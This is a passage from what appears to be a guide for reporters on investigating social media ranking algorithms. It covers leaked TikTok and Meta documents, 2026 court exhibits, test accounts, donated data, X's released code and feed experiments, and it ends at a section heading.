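In December 2021 Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal TikTok document headed "TikTok Algo 101". His source was allowed to read it but not to share it, and was worried that the app was pushing "sad" videos that could lead to self-harm. A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that the document was genuine and said engineers had written it for non-technical colleagues. It gave this formula:

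**score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)**

*P* is a predicted probability and *E* an expected viewing time. The *V* terms appear to be weights, which would make this the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and X use. The document gave no values for them, and its writers warned that the real equation was much more complicated. Smith's article established the general form of TikTok's value model and two of the company's goals, retention and time spent, but not how much a like counted relative to a minute of viewing.

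More TikTok material came out by accident in October 2024, when Kentucky sued the company over harm to young users. The state's lawyers had covered confidential passages of their complaint with black boxes, but the text was still in the file. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio copied the hidden text and pasted it into another document. NPR also reported on the material, and a judge then sealed the whole complaint at the state's request.

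In one hidden passage, Kentucky's lawyers quoted an internal report that had found many "not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and alleged that TikTok changed its ranking algorithm to show fewer of them. Another covered a tool that prompts teenagers to limit their time in the app. In a test, the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

TikTok called the publication irresponsible and said the complaint used misleading quotations and outdated documents. The objection to the complaint deserves some weight because a complaint contains one side's selection, often only a few words from each document. Readers of this one could not see when the alleged ranking change launched, how large it was or what reason the engineers gave. The time-tool result is more solid because it is a measurement with a clear meaning.

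The case also shows that to hide an employee's name in a leaked file, journalists have to delete the name from the file before publishing it, because drawing a box over the name hides it only on the screen.

### A limit in dollars

The most explicit trade-off in these documents concerns advertising. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on internal Meta papers about fraudulent ads. The full text is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page for the award the work won, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Revenue for the first half of that year was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, noting that legitimate ads blocked by mistake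 also counted towards the total.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone did not dispute the figure but replied that it came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's words suggest that staff treated it as binding. A record of the team asking to exceed it, and of the answer, would show whether it was. Others repeated the figure with more certainty. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) described guardrails that "blocked" the anti-fraud team, and Fortune (2025) called the figure the most revenue Meta was willing to give up.

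Like YouTube's minimums, this limit sets an exchange rate between harm and money. Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.28 per thousand ads shown. If removing an ad loses everything it would have earned, the team could remove about 105 billion ads before losing $135 million. That is seven days' worth of these ads in six months, or 4% of the total. The team could remove more if honest ads filled the empty spaces, and fewer if it blocked honest ads by mistake. After reaching the limit, a team that kept to it would have to leave the remaining likely scams in place, even though removing another thousand would cost Meta about $1.28.

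Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. At 95% certainty, 19 of every 20 banned advertisers would be fraudulent, so the threshold implies another exchange rate, in which one wrongful ban is about as bad as letting 19 fraudsters keep advertising.

Suspected fraudsters below the threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction. The higher price works much like a demotion in a feed. Stone said that in tests of these "penalty bids", scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. He also called Meta's estimate that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned ads "rough and overly-inclusive", but declined to give a corrected figure.

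These limits applied to advertising. For changes to the ranking of ordinary posts, the known guardrails concern visits and interactions, and the advertising limits don't show that Meta set a dollar limit there too.

In a second article, Horwitz and Engen Tham had trouble establishing who had approved a decision. A Meta team had cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from China during the second half of 2024. A later document recorded that staff had been "asked to pause" after "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The reporters wrote that they could not learn what Zuckerberg had done. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. The document links Zuckerberg to the pause but is too vague to show that he ordered it.

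### Court exhibits in 2026

Leakers can take only what they have access to, while lawyers suing a company can demand documents from across the business and question their authors under oath. The company can also respond with documents of its own. In 2026, trials against Meta in Los Angeles, New Mexico, Oakland and Tennessee therefore gave reporters material that no single employee could have collected.

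Much of this material became public because judges required it. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required lawyers in a school district's case against several platforms to release each admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. the same day. The same judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, presided over the Oakland trial. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled that a party's calling material confidential or proprietary was not enough reason to seal what she had cited. She left other sealing disputes for later and kept employees' names sealed.

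*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, quotes the exhibit most directly about ranking, a Meta research presentation from June 2023: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." A reporter would next need to find out whether this describes the weights or the predictions, since teenagers may simply like and comment more than adults do. The sentence is good evidence that engagement dominated teenagers' feeds, but it doesn't show that anyone chose heavier engagement weights for them.

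The judge cited each exhibit by number and page, which makes checking much easier. His ruling also carries more weight than the Oakland order because he made findings after hearing both sides' witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers was deciding only whether the case should go to trial and, because Meta had brought the motion, had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the states. Her order quotes an employee's worry that "driving sessions" encouraged Meta to make its product more addictive, which shows that there was something to dispute but does not establish that the employee was right.

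Other exhibits concern goals, including a 2016 email the states produced in Oakland that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, told the Tennessee jury in August that the algorithm "is not tuned to maximize time spent", MLex (2026) reports. The email doesn't contradict her, because it was written ten years earlier and states a company goal, not a ranking weight, but it is relevant to the accounts Meta has given of its past.

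In Los Angeles, lawyers showed messages in which insiders described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", according to Luciano-Adams. The insiders may have known the system well, but their remark is an opinion and doesn't identify a specific weight, date or decision.

The Los Angeles coverage also shows why a reporter should look at the exhibit itself. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) dates a document about the loyalty of 11-year-old Facebook users to 2020, but Luciano-Adams dates a presentation with almost the same finding to 2018. There may have been two documents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

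The Oakland trial also revealed the figures that Meta's lawyers had cut from the 2023 slides for Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). Teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. Jurors learned of the cuts from a staff chat that Meta had partly withheld as confidential legal advice. Midway through the trial, Gonzalez Rogers found that the withheld passages were business advice, overruled an earlier decision and released the full text.

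Francesco Fogu, a director of product design who took part in the chat, testified that data removed from the start of the slides appeared later in them. He said the meeting with Mosseri led to stronger protections for teenagers. Comparing the original and final slides would show how much Mosseri saw. The figures measure exposure, which could differ between teenagers and adults because of the weights, the accounts they follow or what they linger on.

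Courts can also help establish who knew what. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports that a judge ordered Meta to hand over records of who had worked on and viewed dozens of exhibits. Unlike a distribution list, such records can show that an executive opened a document, though not that the executive read it or agreed with it.

Much remains hidden. The Oakland settlement in August ended the trial before the states had shown all the evidence they might have used. In September a judge told Meta to reconsider its claims of legal confidentiality over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes more material that emerged in October, including an internal goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor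 who links social media to poor mental health. None of the exhibits discussed here gives the weight of a like, a comment or a second of viewing on Instagram.

### Selection and risk

Both sides in a lawsuit choose which documents to use, and they can cite different findings from the same document. In Oakland, the states cited a survey in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta pointed out that 41% in the same document felt better about the experience. Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and someone looking for evidence of harm will copy more warnings than reports of routine success. Her collection can therefore show that staff raised a problem, but not how often they raised problems that turned out to be minor.

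One of Meta's senior data analysts told the Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because a famous leak had shown him how others would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. But releasing whole studies would address selective quotation better than withholding them.

Leaks can also change what later documents contain. In the 2023 chat, one member of Instagram's well-being team guessed that the lawyers' motive for editing the slides was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the Journal's series. If she was right, reporters should expect the company's later presentations to omit some of the most damaging numbers, and should ask for drafts.

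Sources take the greatest risk. Records of who viewed a document can help a court trace it, but they could also help a company identify the leaker, especially if few people had opened it. Reporters can reduce the danger by quoting documents that many employees could read and describing, without reproducing, those that few could. American law protects employees who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission much better than those who give documents to a newspaper, which is one reason to see a lawyer first, as Haugen did.

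Deleting messages can protect a source but cause problems if the source later testifies. Meta tried to stop Béjar from testifying in Oakland because he had deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The judge refused to bar him, but said she might tell jurors that they could hold the missing messages against the states, according to Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026). A source who expects to give evidence needs legal advice about what to keep before setting messages to disappear.

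### Did the reporting change any weights?

The two best-known reports on Facebook's weights came after the changes they might seem to have caused. Facebook had already set the angry reaction's weight to zero when the Post's article appeared. It announced wider tests of a lower weight for comments and shares on political posts a month before the Journal reported Zuckerberg's earlier resistance. Hagey and Horwitz link that move partly to user surveys.

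The Journal's series had a clearer effect on Facebook's product plans than on its recommender weights. In September 2021, less than two weeks after the Journal published its article on Instagram and teenage girls, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children.

TikTok offers a better candidate for a ranking change. In mid-December 2021 it said it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. The announcement came 11 days after Smith's article, but also after the Journal had asked TikTok to comment on a forthcoming investigation of eating-disorder videos. The timing suggests that press attention hastened the announcement, though nobody outside TikTok can say which inquiry mattered or how long engineers had been working on the tests. A rule about variety also differs from a new weight on likes or viewing time.

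Meta denied that the 0.15% figure in Reuters' advertising investigation was a fixed limit, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring a later change.

To show that reporting caused a new weight, a journalist would need an internal record in which the people making the decision gave the coverage as a reason. The closest record in the Facebook documents is a July 2020 question to communications staff about which weight for the angry reaction would be easier to defend. That question predates the coverage. Staff were already considering that they might have to explain a weight to outsiders more than a year before any outsider knew the weight.

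## Testing a feed with automated accounts, donated data and published code

Leaks and court exhibits show what a company's staff wrote about a feed, often years later. To find out what the feed recommends now, an outsider can run test accounts, ask real users for a record of what they saw, or read the ranking code if the company publishes it. Researchers need these methods more than they used to. Messing pointed out that when Twitter released its code in 2023, it had just priced most academics out of its data service by charging about $500,000 a year.

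### Automated accounts

An automated test account follows a script. A careful test goes roughly like this:

1. Create new accounts, each with its own browser and internet address, so that the platform doesn't treat them as one person.
2. Write the script, including viewing times, before the test begins.
3. Run several accounts on the same script, to see how much identical accounts differ by chance.
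4. Record everything the feed offers, and have people who don't know which script an account followed label the posts.

The Wall Street Journal used more than 100 automated accounts to test TikTok in 2021. Reporters gave each one an age, a location and interests, but the accounts showed their interests only by lingering on videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos. After it had seen 224 videos, in about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression.

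The test is good evidence that TikTok can quickly detect an interest from viewing time alone, but poor evidence of what most sad people see. TikTok made the valid but limited objection that real people have more varied interests than a script. Suppose 10 of the first 100 videos are sad. A script finishes all 10 and none of the other 90. A person who is a bit low might finish 6 of the 10 sad videos and 36 of the others, and that difference, 60% against 40%, could easily be chance. The system gets a much clearer signal from the script, so it narrows the feed faster and further. Facebook's "Carol" account had the same weakness.

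Tests with automated accounts can also understate a problem, because a new account has no friends who send it videos and doesn't search for things late at night.

### Separating the recommender from the user

People may watch a lot of extreme videos because the recommender suggested them or because they looked for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate these causes on YouTube in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024). Several automated accounts first watched the same videos as one real user, so that YouTube had the same history for each account. One account then kept watching what the real user had watched next. The others instead picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion or choosing one at random.

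On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the account that copied the person. The gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos. In a related test, accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly.

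The comparison makes this much better evidence about the recommender than a lone scripted account can give. But nobody follows recommendations blindly, and a person's tastes at the start of the test may partly come from years of earlier recommendations. An average can also hide a few people whom the system pushes towards extremes. According to Ghasemian and colleagues, researchers still dispute whether YouTube's recommendations lean in one political direction.

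News organisations have started to include comparison accounts too. In 2025 Sky News ran nine new accounts on X for a month and collected about 90,000 posts. Three accounts had left-wing interests, three had right-wing interests and three had no political interests. The non-political accounts saw roughly twice as much right-wing as left-wing political content. Including them makes the test sounder than one that uses only partisan accounts, because their assigned interests can't explain the political posts they were shown.

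The result doesn't show that X gives right-wing posts a higher weight. There may have been more of them to recommend, or they may have drawn more replies. To narrow down the cause, a tester would also need to sample the posts that X could have shown but didn't.

### Donated data

In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what they were shown. This avoids the invented behaviour of automated accounts, but raises problems of recruitment and privacy.

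In 2020 The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, launched Citizen Browser and paid a panel of more than 1,000 people to install it. The software recorded what Facebook showed them and was designed to remove personal details before reporters saw the data. In January 2021 The Markup reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel were political, although Facebook had said it had stopped recommending such groups.

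The panel was small, and the software worked only on desktop computers, while most people use Facebook on phones. Neither fault matters much for this finding, because a company that says it has stopped doing something is wrong if the thing keeps happening to any ordinary group of users. They would matter a great deal if The Markup had claimed that 12% of groups recommended to all Americans were political.

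Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people installed its RegretsReporter extension, and in 2021 Mozilla published an analysis of 3,362 reported videos. YouTube had recommended 71% of them. But a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time, so recommended videos would make up about that share of the regrets even if they were no worse than others. Mozilla also made a more useful comparison, finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Even this figure depends on people who cared enough about the problem to install the extension and file a report.

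In 2025 the Washington Post gathered data without an extension by asking TikTok users to download their own viewing histories and send them in. Using histories from nearly 900 Americans, it found that watching videos about mental health led to more of the same than watching videos on many other subjects did, and that they were harder to get rid of by skipping. This fits the Journal's result from four years earlier, and it comes from people's ordinary use of the app. But people who answer a newspaper's appeal differ from other TikTok users, and a viewing history doesn't record why the app chose each video.

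Researchers can correct some of the bias by weighting the panel. Suppose 20% of a panel is under 30, and young people see a certain kind of post 30% of the time while everyone else sees it 10% of the time. The panel's average is 14%. If 40% of the platform's users are under 30, the correct figure is 18%. Weighting can't correct for something nobody measured, such as how worried the volunteers were about the platform when they signed up.

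Donated data also raises a problem of consent, because a participant can agree to share a feed but the friends whose posts appear in it haven't agreed. In August 2021 Facebook cited privacy when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were donating data on political ads. The researchers said they collected nothing private about users' friends. A project can reduce the privacy risk by removing names on the participant's device, keeping only public posts and setting a date for deleting the raw data. It should also tell participants which of their own habits the data will reveal.

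Some projects combine donated data with automated accounts. Ghasemian and colleagues used viewing records from 128 American adults whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen tracked between October 2021 and December 2022. The records listed the YouTube videos people opened but not the suggestions beside them, so automated accounts watched the same sequences, of 30 to 120 videos each, and saved the top 30 suggestions after every video. This method protects participants' privacy and uses realistic behaviour, but it reconstructs what YouTube would suggest to someone with that history, which may differ from what the person saw.

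### What the published code revealed

Analysts can learn from published code whether a company has written a particular rule, which they cannot establish with any number of test accounts. Searching the code for suspicious words is not enough. They also have to find out which product the code belongs to, whether the ranking system uses it, and whether it changes a score or only measures something.

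Readers of the code Twitter released in 2023 made mistakes on each of these points. Some thought they had found a rule that pushed down posts about Ukraine. Messing found that the rule applied to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, rather than to ordinary posts in the timeline. Others published what they took to be ranking weights, but the numbers came from a search tool.

The most famous discovery was a set of labels for posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. According to code comments quoted by Fortune (2023), the labels were "used purely for metrics collection" and to check that changes didn't hurt one group more than another. Musk said he hadn't known about them. Twitter soon deleted the code for the labels, but old versions remain on GitHub, the site that hosts it. Messing noted that the measurements went to the system Twitter had used to judge experiments. They could therefore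 have influenced which changes reached users, even though they didn't add to a post's score.

The labels in Twitter's earlier code show only that the company measured Musk's posts, but in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann said that the code had directly revealed preferences for them. The evidence that engineers boosted Musk's posts a thousandfold came from insiders, weeks before the code was released.

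Twitter also disclosed that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the effect on these posts' reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the competing posts and on how users reacted. He considered the formula for weighing likes, replies and other actions the most important part of the release. Twitter kept this formula separate from the code because it changed so often.

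The release did not include the trained models, the data used to train them, or most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts. Narayanan thought the data mattered more than the code, because different programs trained on the same behaviour usually recommend similar things.

X began a new series of releases in 2026. On 10 January Musk promised to publish the current algorithm within seven days and then every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The code appeared on 20 January.

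| Release | Weights | Trained model | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately | None | Outline of the old system, labels, subscriber boost |
| January 2026 | Withheld | None | Outline of the new system |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small demonstration model | A version that runs from start to finish, classifiers, placing of ads |
| August 2026 | Published | Small demonstration model | Filters, training code, artificial data for experiments |

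X left the weights out of its January code release "for security reasons", so that release was less informative about them than the one in 2023. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that such releases give a false sense that someone could use them for an audit. Posts telling creators how to benefit from the code spread widely, and one got more than 350,000 views, but Thickstun said that nobody could draw those conclusions from what X had published.

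Even specialists can misjudge what has changed. X's 2023 formula already used predictions of what each user would do, but Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz told Engadget that the old system had ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies, and that the new one predicts behaviour instead. A clearer change is that X now uses a single large model for most judgements of relevance. In its notes for the May release, X (2026) said it had removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb. Wiedemann was right that this makes the code less revealing, because any bias the model has learned from users' behaviour won't appear as a readable line of code.

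The May release let outsiders run the system with a small, two-layer model. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. People can run the ranker outside the company, as Keith Coleman of X said, but the demonstration model will not make the same predictions as the much larger one on X's servers.

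The August code revealed some policies that X hadn't announced. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, Clayton Bax traced a system that looks for coordinated spam in replies. When it finds some, it sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a label that limits who sees it. The system skips threads started by anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers, as well as replies from accounts that have a high internal reputation score or the grey badge X gives to governments and officials.

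There may be good reasons for both rules. Spam does less damage under a post that few people read, and X calls such threads "low blast radius". But the rules give small accounts less protection, and a tester watching the feed would have struggled to work out why.

X withheld the instructions it gives the language model in this system, saying spammers could use them. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* also reports that X left out some abuse rules and parts connected with Grok, its AI model. This is a reasonable precaution. Outsiders can therefore see what happens to a reply once the system has flagged it, but not what the model has been told to flag.

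X introduced a tool called "Under the Hood" at the same time. It gives users a file summarising the labels that limited the reach of their account or posts over the past month. If enough people donated these files, researchers could check whether some groups receive more labels than others. Antipov reports that the tool was at first open only to a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had at least 10 posts in the past month. Such a study would therefore miss new users and people who rarely post.

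### Does the live system match the code?

In July 2026, Musk promised that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matched what ran on its servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later he said that the release and the outside audit would happen the following month. X had not yet named the auditors or explained how they would work, as IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) noted. There was reason for caution because, in Hutchinson's view, X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026).

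The August release covered the For You timeline, not the entire codebase. Pensler reports that some unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, but reading the code doesn't establish what the servers run. Coverage of the release doesn't name an auditor or describe a comparison with the live system. Bax concluded that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code matches the live system without the production model. On this evidence, X partly kept its promise to publish the code but has not shown that it kept its promise of third-party checks.

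An auditor inside X could properly check whether the published code produces the feeds users see. The auditor could pick, say, 1,000 recent requests at random, run each one through the code with the real model and the same user data, and compare the resulting list with what the user received. Any differences would need an explanation. The auditor would have to repeat the check because X changes its weights every few weeks. Each check would also have to cover every experiment running at the time. Antipov notes that some settings, including those for promoting new authors, depend on the user's test group.

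Outsiders can still catch a mismatch between the published code and the live system. According to Antipov, the August code removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking. Researchers could check feeds donated by volunteers for older posts that weren't ads. If they found many, either the code would be incomplete or the live system would differ from it. If they found none among 10,000 posts, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000, assuming the posts were independent. That would be evidence about this one rule, not about the weights, and a company could follow all the rules that are easy to check while changing one that is harder to check.

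### Inferring weights from a feed

All of these methods except reading code observe what a system produces, so anyone using them has to infer its weights and the reasons for them. Each weight multiplies a prediction, so a reply weight of 5 with a predicted 4% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a weight of 10 with a 2% chance. Someone who sees only the feed therefore can't tell whether the company values replies highly or its model predicts a lot of them.

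A sudden change is more informative than a steady pattern, but it can still have more than one explanation. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, and reposts by 238%, after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. They suggested that X might have changed its algorithm in his favour. A commenter on Slashdot objected that the endorsement was huge news, so his posts would have spread further anyway. A gunman also shot Trump at a rally that day. The timing fits either a new boost or a burst of public interest, and only X's records of ranking changes could settle which it was.

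Testers need further evidence to infer why a company chose a weight. Even if they could prove that a reply weight favoured angry posts, the people who set it might have wanted to encourage conversation, as Facebook's staff said they did.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the question:

1. To find out whether something can happen, such as a 13-year-old's new account getting videos about self-harm, run automated accounts. A few clear cases are enough.
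2. To find out how many people it happens to, collect donated data from a panel that resembles the platform's users, and weight the results.
3. To find out whether the recommender or the user's own choices are responsible, give automated accounts a real person's history and then let some of them follow the recommendations.
4. To find out whether the company has written a rule for it, read the code if there is any, then check whether real feeds are consistent with the rule.
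5. To find out whether it changes what people think or feel, run a randomised experiment on real users, like the one with 4,965 X users that Nature Asia describes.

Many tests compare two groups of accounts, and the commonest mistake is to run too few. Suppose a newsroom wants to know whether accounts registered as teenagers see more videos about dieting than accounts registered as adults. It expects about 10% in one group and wants a good chance of detecting 12% in the other. The usual formula, applied earlier to Instagram's survey, gives the number of videos needed in each group:

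**videos per group = 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) / gap²**

With an average rate of 11% and a gap of 2 percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.02², or about 3,916 videos. At 200 videos per account, 20 accounts per group would seem to be enough.

But the formula assumes that every video is an independent piece of evidence. Once an account has seen a few diet videos, it will probably see more, so 200 videos from one account are worth much less than one video from each of 200 accounts. To allow for this, multiply the number of videos by:

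**1 + (videos per account − 1) × r**

Here *r* measures how alike the videos within one account are, from 0 (no more alike than videos from different accounts) to 1 (identical). Researchers can estimate it with a short pilot. The table uses a modest assumed value of 0.05.

| Rates to tell apart | Videos per account | Videos per group, if independent | Videos per group, corrected | Accounts per group |
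|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 204 | 2,234 | 12 |
| 10% and 12% | 200 | 3,916 | 42,880 | 215 |
| 10% and 12% | 2,000 | 3,916 | 395,320 | 198 |

The newsroom therefore needs 215 accounts in each group, not 20. Running every account ten times as long would reduce that number by only 17. With three accounts per group and 200 videos per account, the test could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 10% against 32%.

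The same caution applies to published studies that report very many observations. Ghasemian and colleagues based their benchmark on 9,848 viewing sessions, but these overlapped and came from 97 people, so for a question about how people differ, the sample size is much closer to 97.

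## Experiments that change real users' feeds

Suppose donated data showed that people whose feeds contain more angry posts dislike the other political party more. The feed might have made them hostile, or they might have been hostile already and followed angry accounts because of it. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations because researchers assign feeds at random, as companies do in A/B tests.

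### Taking control of a feed

A company can run such a test whenever it likes, but outsiders first need some way to alter what people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension on X. (The journal Science published the study in 2025.) It works like this:

1. A participant opens the For You feed in a desktop browser, and X sends a batch of posts.
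2. The extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and sends it to the researchers' server.
3. A language model labels the posts, and the server moves some of them up or down.
4. The extension displays the new order. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens, for the control group too, so the delay can't explain a difference between the groups.
5. From time to time the extension inserts a short survey between posts.

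In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues applied the method to Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They tested five ways of reordering or adding posts, including three that had won a competition among researchers. Their participants browsed the altered feeds, whereas no participants browsed the YouTube lists that Ghasemian and colleagues reordered.

A browser extension can't change a phone app. It also works only on posts the platform has already picked, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) points out, so it is much better for testing a demotion than for testing a formula that chooses from thousands of candidates. Piccardi and colleagues partly got around this second limit by using posts from other participants' feeds.

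Researchers can also use a platform's own settings. X lets people choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. This method tests the real ranking system, but only as a whole. It also depends on participants staying on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

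Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady's team used this to write three complete ranking methods, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Researchers can also work with the company that runs a platform, as Andrew Guess and his co-authors did with Meta during the 2020 US election.

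| Experiment | People | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and co-authors, with Meta | Over 20,000 on each of Facebook and Instagram | Three months around the 2020 election | Time order instead of ranking |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Seven weeks in summer 2023 | Ranking on or off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Ten days in summer 2024, with altered feeds for the last seven | Hostile political posts higher or lower |
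| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | Six months from September 2024 | Five rankings meant to reduce hostility or inform |
| Brady's team | 2,000 on Bluesky | Eight weeks around the 2024 election | Engagement ranking, time order, or a feed that limits extreme users |

All five took place in the United States.

### What people react to and what they say they want

Two prominent studies of X compared feeds without changing what anyone saw from day to day. For one of them, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order. Since each person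 judged both lists, differences between people can't explain the results.

The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to time order, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings usually spread.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author sounds angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

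Readers also judged the ranked tweets to be more hostile towards their political opponents (+0.24) and felt worse about those opponents after reading them (by 0.17). They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in time order. This is direct evidence of the gap between impulse and considered judgement that Kleinberg and colleagues described in theory.

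Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness, when they saw the ranked feed. The team had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for retention and that people return to what cheers them up.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. These lists were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but partisanship fell almost entirely because they dropped tweets by the other side. The lists contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much as before towards the other one. A company that gave survey answers a large weight might therefore produce a calmer feed in which people rarely see tweets from the other side.

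People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties against tweets that attacked political opponents, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without narrowing the mix of tweets. This is a good reason to use a survey signal and a separate penalty for hostility in the same formula. The evidence is still thin, because Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the twenty tweets, and nobody used the new lists as a feed. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats.

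The other comparison received more attention than its design justifies. In August 2026, Engadget ran the headline *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*. The study appears to be *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether X promotes posts expressing the values that people say they hold. It did not measure anger or the effect of a feed on anyone.

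The team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and had them rank the 19 values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people weight by personal importance. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. The researchers then checked which of those posts X promoted into the For You feed. A correlation of 1 would mean that X promoted values in exactly the person's order of importance, and −1 would mean it promoted them in the reverse order.

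| Compared with the person's stated values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values X promotes | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person reposts | | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the person likes | | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the person replies to | | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), so the mismatch arises when X selects among them. X tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats. The evidence therefore seems to support a partisan difference, but not the claim that X works against Republicans' values.

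Epstein and colleagues suspect that the reply weight causes the mismatch. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and because X counts a predicted reply for much more than a predicted like (ten times as much in August 2026), the model learns to show them more of those posts. This explanation fits the table and would matter a great deal to anyone setting the reply weight. But the authors say it still needs a causal test, which would lower the influence of predicted replies for a random half of users to see whether the mismatch shrinks. Their engagement data are also sparse. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, which would be only about 65 of the 961 actions with value labels.

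### Moving hostile posts up and down

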